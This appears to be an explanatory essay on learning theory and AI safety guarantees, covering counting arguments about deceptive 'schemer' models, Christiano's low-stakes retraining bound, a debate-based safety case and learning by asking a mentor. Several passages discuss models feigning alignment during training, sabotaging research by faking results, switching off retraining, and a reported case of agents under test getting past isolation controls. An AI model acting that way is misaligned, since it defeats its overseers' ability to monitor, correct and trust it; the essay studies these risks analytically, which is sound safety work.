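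The result depends on the details of training. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that it does not hold for losses that approach zero too slowly, and Soudry and colleagues note that other training algorithms, such as Adam, have a different bias. The result alone also does not show that the classifier will generalise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this requires a margin bound, which shows that classifiers with a large margin do well on new data. The standard margin bounds assume i.i.d. examples.

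This further step can fail when a lender learns only whether accepted applicants repay. Suppose the lender measures income and debt relative to a baseline. Its records contain borrowers with income 1 and debt 0, who repaid, and borrowers with income 0 and debt 1, who defaulted. The maximum-margin classifier is ŵ = (1, −1), or income minus debt. It gives applicants with income 1 and debt 2 a score of −1, so the lender rejects them. If these applicants would repay, adding their records would change the classifier to (3, −1), which accepts them. But the lender never obtains those records, so gradient descent keeps converging to (1, −1).

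The theorem holds in this example, but the margin bound does not apply to the whole population of applicants, because the lender's records do not represent it. In other loops, the theorem can fail. If people react to each new model, applicants with the same features may repay in one round and default in the next, so no classifier fits all the records. If the data eventually stop changing, the theorem applies from then on, because it allows any starting weights. The final classifier then has the maximum margin for whatever data set the loop produced.

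### Counting possible goals

Predicting the goals of a large neural network is much harder. One well-known attempt is the counting argument, according to which a model that does well in training is likely to be deceptive. Deceptive models, also called schemers, behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later. The argument's premise is that almost any long-term goal could give a capable model a reason to do this, but only a narrow range of goals would make it sincerely do what its developers want.

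Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this argument, which they take from a report by Joe Carlsmith. They argue that similar reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Suppose a yes-or-no question has 20 possible inputs, and the training data give the answers for ten of them. Then 1,024 functions fit the data, but only one is right about all ten remaining inputs, and the average function is right about half of them. Real networks often do much better, because training is not equally likely to produce each of these functions. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, also rejects counting arguments for deception, in a memo inspired by a draft of their essay.

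Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but replied that the arguments for deception he favours count parameter settings, many of which can produce the same function. Suppose ten bits specify a model. If a function requires particular values for only three bits, 128 of the 1,024 settings produce it. If it requires particular values for all ten, only one setting does. Under this count, simple functions that generalise can be much more likely than functions that memorise the data. The comparison with overfitting therefore no longer refutes the argument for deception, although someone still has to show that deceptive models occupy more settings than honest ones.

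The two sides also mean different things by simplicity. Hubinger used a formal theory in which shorter programs are more likely. Belrose says she would be shocked if neural networks' bias towards simple functions had anything to do with the length of the shortest program.

Other critics of Belrose and Pope point out that networks now generalise well partly because researchers found methods that avoid overfitting. Nobody yet knows which methods avoid deception, so the success against overfitting may be weak evidence about deception. A simple count of parameter settings might also seem to favour honest models, because deception requires long-term planning, which most settings do not produce. Defenders of the counting argument reply that they are concerned with powerful AI, which would already be able to plan.

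The dispute depends on how likely real training is to produce each kind of model, which we can't determine by counting possible goals. A feedback loop makes the count even less informative, because a policy's goal affects which data the policy receives. Like the underrated actions described earlier, a wrong goal can persist if it keeps the policy away from situations where training would correct it.

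### Simplicity and reward in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) offers a more precise way to compare policies. It extends singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theory measures a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ. A low λ means that a relatively large volume of nearby parameter settings performs almost as well.

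The paper analyses an idealised learner that gives each policy a probability that falls exponentially with its estimated regret, here meaning the expected reward that it loses compared with the best policy. After n recorded episodes, the learner favours the region of policies with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ ln n.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.01, and the best policy has zero regret but a λ that is higher by 10. The learner stays with the simple policy until n/ln n reaches 10/0.01 = 1,000, at about 9,100 episodes, and then switches to the best policy.

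Elliott and colleagues allow different policies to collect the episodes, so the episodes can have different distributions. They correct for this with the same kind of weights used in the earlier corrections for selective collection, but their proof requires the episodes to be independent. In real training, earlier episodes influence the policy that collects later ones, so the theorem does not fully cover the feedback loop.

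The theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more reward than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This excludes environments where a bad gamble sometimes succeeds. For policies that are only locally optimal, a further condition must hold, which researchers have to verify case by case. This matters for safety because a policy with a simple but wrong goal would usually be only locally optimal.

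To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained networks to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random place in the others. In one typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks trained with the same settings, the average estimates of λ in these three stages were 28, 126 and 329. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle stage.

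If training had stopped at the middle stage, the mouse would have pursued the corner instead of the cheese. Earlier work found the same behaviour when the cheese was always in the corner during training. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a policy of acquiring resources could prevail in a similar way, because it might be simpler than a separate policy for each of many environments. This is a conjecture, since the theorem describes the idealised learner, whose exact relation to gradient descent is unknown. For the dispute about deception, the coefficient λ is a better quantity to measure than the number of possible goals, but the experiment measured it only for a mouse in a grid, where no policy is deceptive.

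## Safety guarantees from continual retraining

The arguments in the last section try to establish in advance how a model will behave in new situations. We could instead keep retraining the model on the situations it meets, so that it never has to generalise very far. In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Christiano (2021) argues that this would be enough as long as a small number of decisions could never do serious harm. When the situations change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before its mistakes add up to serious harm.

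Suppose that a model makes T decisions, that any one decision can cost at most r compared with the best alternative, and that k decisions pass before a new case can influence the model through retraining. Christiano compares the model with an aligned one, meaning one that acts as people intend. His goal is to keep the total loss relative to the aligned model within a constant multiple of

r × k × √T.

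If the constant is 1, with r = 1 and k = 10, the total loss is at most 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision.

With r = 10,000, the limit is 1,000 per decision over the first 10,000 decisions and 100 per decision over a million. These limits are useless if a typical decision is worth about 1, and the limit falls to 0.1 only after a trillion decisions. For any r, the bound allows k√T decisions of the worst possible kind, which is 1,000 among the first 10,000. A hospital could not accept 1,000 fatal prescriptions, though a video service could survive that many terrible recommendations.

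The √T comes from a standard result about online learning, in which a learner updates after each decision and the losses need not follow any fixed distribution. Let θₜ be the learner's weights at step t, gₜ the slope of the loss there, and θ* the weights of a fixed comparison model. Gradient descent with step size η moves the weights to θₜ − ηgₜ, so

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

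If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never curves downwards, the learner's excess loss at step t is at most gₜ·(θₜ − θ*). Adding up over all the steps cancels every squared distance except the first and the last, which leaves

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where D is the initial distance to θ* and G is the largest slope. With the best step size, this is DG√T. Online-to-batch conversion turns such a bound into a guarantee for new data from a fixed distribution, but Christiano applies it directly to the decisions that the model makes.

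The factor k accounts for the delay, but it is somewhat larger than necessary. If k separate learners took turns, each would receive its feedback before its next decision. Their total loss would be at most k × r√(T/k) = r√(kT). Over the first 10,000 decisions, this bound is 316 instead of 1,000.

### Decisions that change later situations

In a feedback loop, low regret does not necessarily mean good decisions. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the learner's actions, let b be a fixed alternative, and let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the actions so far. Ordinary regret adds up

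fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) − fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, b)

over the rounds. It changes one action at a time and keeps the situation that the learner's earlier actions produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret instead, which adds up

fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − fₜ(b, …, b).

This compares the learner with one that had chosen b from the start.

In one extreme example, a certain first action causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does afterwards. A learner that takes it loses 9,999 over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no other action in a later round would have reduced that round's loss. Its policy regret is 9,999, the loss it would have avoided with a different first action.

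A good plan can also have high ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that we can restate as a shop with two possible prices. The shop earns 0.5 on a day when it charges the same price as on the previous two days. It earns 1 if it changes the price after two equal days, and nothing if the previous two prices differed. A shop that never changes its price earns 5,000 over 10,000 days, and no other plan does better in the long run. Yet its ordinary regret is about 5,000, because on any single day a change would have earned twice as much. Although the paper concludes that no plan can keep both ordinary and policy regret low here, a shop that changes its price every second day also earns about 5,000 and has ordinary regret below zero.

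If an action's effects last at most m rounds, a learner can limit its policy regret by repeating each action for a block of rounds, so that most of the block reflects that action alone. Suppose m = 1 and the learner's ordinary regret over J choices is √J. For a million rounds in blocks of 100, Arora, Dekel and Tewari's formula bounds policy regret at about 20,000, or 0.02 per round. Without blocks, ordinary regret would be 0.001 per round. If effects can last forever, no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret per round shrinks towards zero, as the example of the ruinous first action shows.

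Christiano's definition of utility deals with later effects in another way. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the model makes decision y at step t and every later decision is aligned. Let yₜ be the model's actual decision and yₜ* the aligned one. Then

Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*) = Uₜ(yₜ),

because both sides describe the same course of events, with the model's own decisions up to step t and aligned ones afterwards. The total loss therefore splits into one term for each decision:

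U₁(y₁*) − U_T(y_T) = sum over t of [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

Suppose there are three decisions, and utility is 10 if all of them are aligned. If the model makes the first decision itself, utility falls to 9. It stays at 9 if the model also makes the second, and falls to 7 if it makes all three. The three decisions lower utility by 1, 0 and 2, which add up to the total loss of 3.

The left-hand side of the formula is policy regret relative to the aligned model, while each term on the right concerns a single decision that training can improve. In the example of the ruinous first action, the whole loss of 9,999 now counts against that action, so r is at least 9,999 and the situation clearly isn't low-stakes.

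### What the argument takes for granted

The √T bound does not apply to neural networks because their loss is not convex. Christiano replies that if training fails to find the best weights, this should harm aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also points out that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. In 2021 he considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with an online bound, and said he would change his view if new evidence contradicted it. The plasticity loss described in the section on reinforcement learning is evidence against such a bound. Resets can reduce plasticity loss, so a developer may be able to preserve a network's ability to adapt, but cannot assume that it will persist. The best model that training can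 find may still be worse than the people it replaces.

The derivation also assumes a correct training signal. Estimating Uₜ requires judging all the later consequences of a decision, assuming that later decisions are aligned. Christiano notes that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, so he settles for doing as well in expectation as an aligned model would, given what people know at the time. Judging a random sample of decisions, like the random checks described earlier, would save effort but would not make difficult decisions easier to judge. A wrong signal can do harm even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps. If people cannot understand the steps, AI systems could still make the world much worse, and retraining on people's judgements would not stop them.

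Finally, retraining has to continue. Christiano's low-stakes condition requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. The number r does not fully measure this danger, because Uₜ assumes that decisions after step t are aligned. A decision that switches off retraining might register as only a small loss, since aligned decisions would switch it back on. In reality, the model would stop improving, and its losses could then grow in proportion to T.

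### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses Christiano's argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and reset the data centre.

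The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a model that imitates human judges decides which of them earns the reward. The aim is to make honesty the winning strategy even on questions that a human judge could not answer alone. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. When both debaters play those strategies, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
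3. Retraining keeps the share of mistakes small during deployment.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few mistakes.

Christiano's argument supports the third claim. During deployment, further debates judge every answer and action, and the company retrains the agent every k steps. Debate training leaves some share e of mistakes that retraining does not remove, so Buhl and colleagues suggest a total loss of order

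r k √T + r e T.

With r = 1, k = 10 and e = 0.02, the average loss per decision is at most 0.12 over 10,000 decisions and at most 0.03 over a million. This upper bound never falls below 0.02, however long retraining continues.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes five bad actions in one run. If the bad actions occur independently, about one run in 300 contains five or more. But if they come in groups of five, one run in five does, at the same error rate. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop bad actions in different runs from adding up, but it does not stop them from clustering within a run. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the agent uses its mistakes in the most harmful way, and add a separate check in which the final paper has to pass several debates.

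One reason given for treating the setting as low-stakes is that the agent can affect the world only through what leaves the data centre. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that actions before retraining are not always low-stakes. According to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026), agents under test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and ran code on another company's production systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

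The first claim also has a gap, because rewards can reinforce only the strategies that a model tries. If the model never tries a strategy that would earn more, training can level off while it is still far from its best play, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of what the reward favours. The underrated actions in the section on reinforcement learning persist for the same reason. The safety case therefore needs assurance that the model has tried the strategies its reward favours. Buhl and colleagues say that they do not know how to obtain robust assurance of this, and call it a major gap. Such assurance would also be much less useful if the reward were wrong, because better exploration would then help the model find strategies that exploit the error.

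Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques make the whole argument strong. They expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but think it might hold for earlier systems that do alignment research under careful conditions. For higher stakes, one of their ideas is to generate many candidate actions and judge them before the agent acts.

### When one failure is irreversible

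Evan Hubinger has objected that online learning hardly changes the risk of catastrophe. A model making its thousandth decision after learning from the first 999 is in the same position as a model deployed after training on 999 examples. If ordinary training can produce a model with the wrong goal, so can online training. Retraining after a catastrophic decision can prevent a repeat, but a catastrophe is by definition unrecoverable. Online learning may even be more dangerous, because the model learns while acting in the world rather than in a sandbox.

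Christiano's argument is compatible with this objection. He assumes that no single decision can be catastrophic, and treats preventing catastrophes as a separate problem. The prospect of correction might still discourage a deceptive model from misbehaving often, but such a model could behave well until it had a chance to stop the retraining.

A low average risk is not enough when failures are irreversible. If each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 decisions is 9.5%. If the risk per decision is one in 10,000, that chance rises to 63%, and if it is one in 100, a catastrophe is practically certain.

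### Asking a mentor before acting

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) aims to limit this total risk. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

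The guarantee by Plaut and colleagues requires that knowledge transfers between similar situations, a condition they call local generalisation. If the agent in situation x takes the action that the mentor would choose in another situation x′, its payoff may differ from that of the mentor's action in x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning. Thresholds on a line are not learnable in this sense if an opponent can place each new point exactly, as in the earlier example. Plaut and colleagues exclude such cases either by choosing a simpler class or by requiring the situations to be spread out. Thresholds are learnable under the second condition, because the environment may react to the agent and choose a new distribution in each round but cannot concentrate the probability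 on a few points.

The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives them equal weights. In each round:

1. With a small probability p, the agent asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that this policy proposes.
3. It compares the present situation with stored situations in which the mentor took that action. If even the nearest is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer.
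4. If a stored situation is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits how much risk each departure adds. Suppose each situation is described by a single number, with L = 1 and a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm's settings allow about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total added risk is at most about 0.01. The agent asks for help in about 10% of rounds. As the number of rounds T grows, both the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help tend to zero.

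With n features, the added risk after T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), so both fall very slowly when situations have many features. For ten features and a million rounds, these formulas give an added risk of 0.52 and questions in 72% of rounds. Reducing the added risk to 0.01 would take about 10⁴² rounds. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become both safe and independent, but these rates are far too slow to certify a system with many features.

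Plaut and colleagues also prove that local generalisation alone is not enough to guarantee safety. Suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. The wrong action carries no risk at a section's edges and a risk of 1 in 20,000 at its centre, so local generalisation holds with L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It picks the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per round. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11), or one in 80,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

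Where Christiano's argument assumes low stakes, the theorem assumes a mentor who can answer before the agent acts. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, since regret measures only the risk the agent adds to the mentor's own. It also depends on a measure of distance that reflects danger. A wet road and an icy one can look almost the same in camera images, so a driving agent might copy what the mentor did on the wet road and never ask about the ice. The agent doesn't need to know L, but if L is large, even situations a small distance apart can differ greatly in risk.

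The theorem also uses ordinary regret, which measures the mentor's performance in the situations that the agent's own actions produced. If the agent drives into a place where even the mentor would probably crash, the crash adds little to the agent's regret. For regret to account for the wrong turn, the payoff for that turn would have to include the danger it leads to, as Christiano's utility does. Plaut and colleagues leave open the related question of whether an agent that gets only one attempt, in an environment where some actions are irreversible, can earn nearly as much reward as possible while asking for help less and less often.
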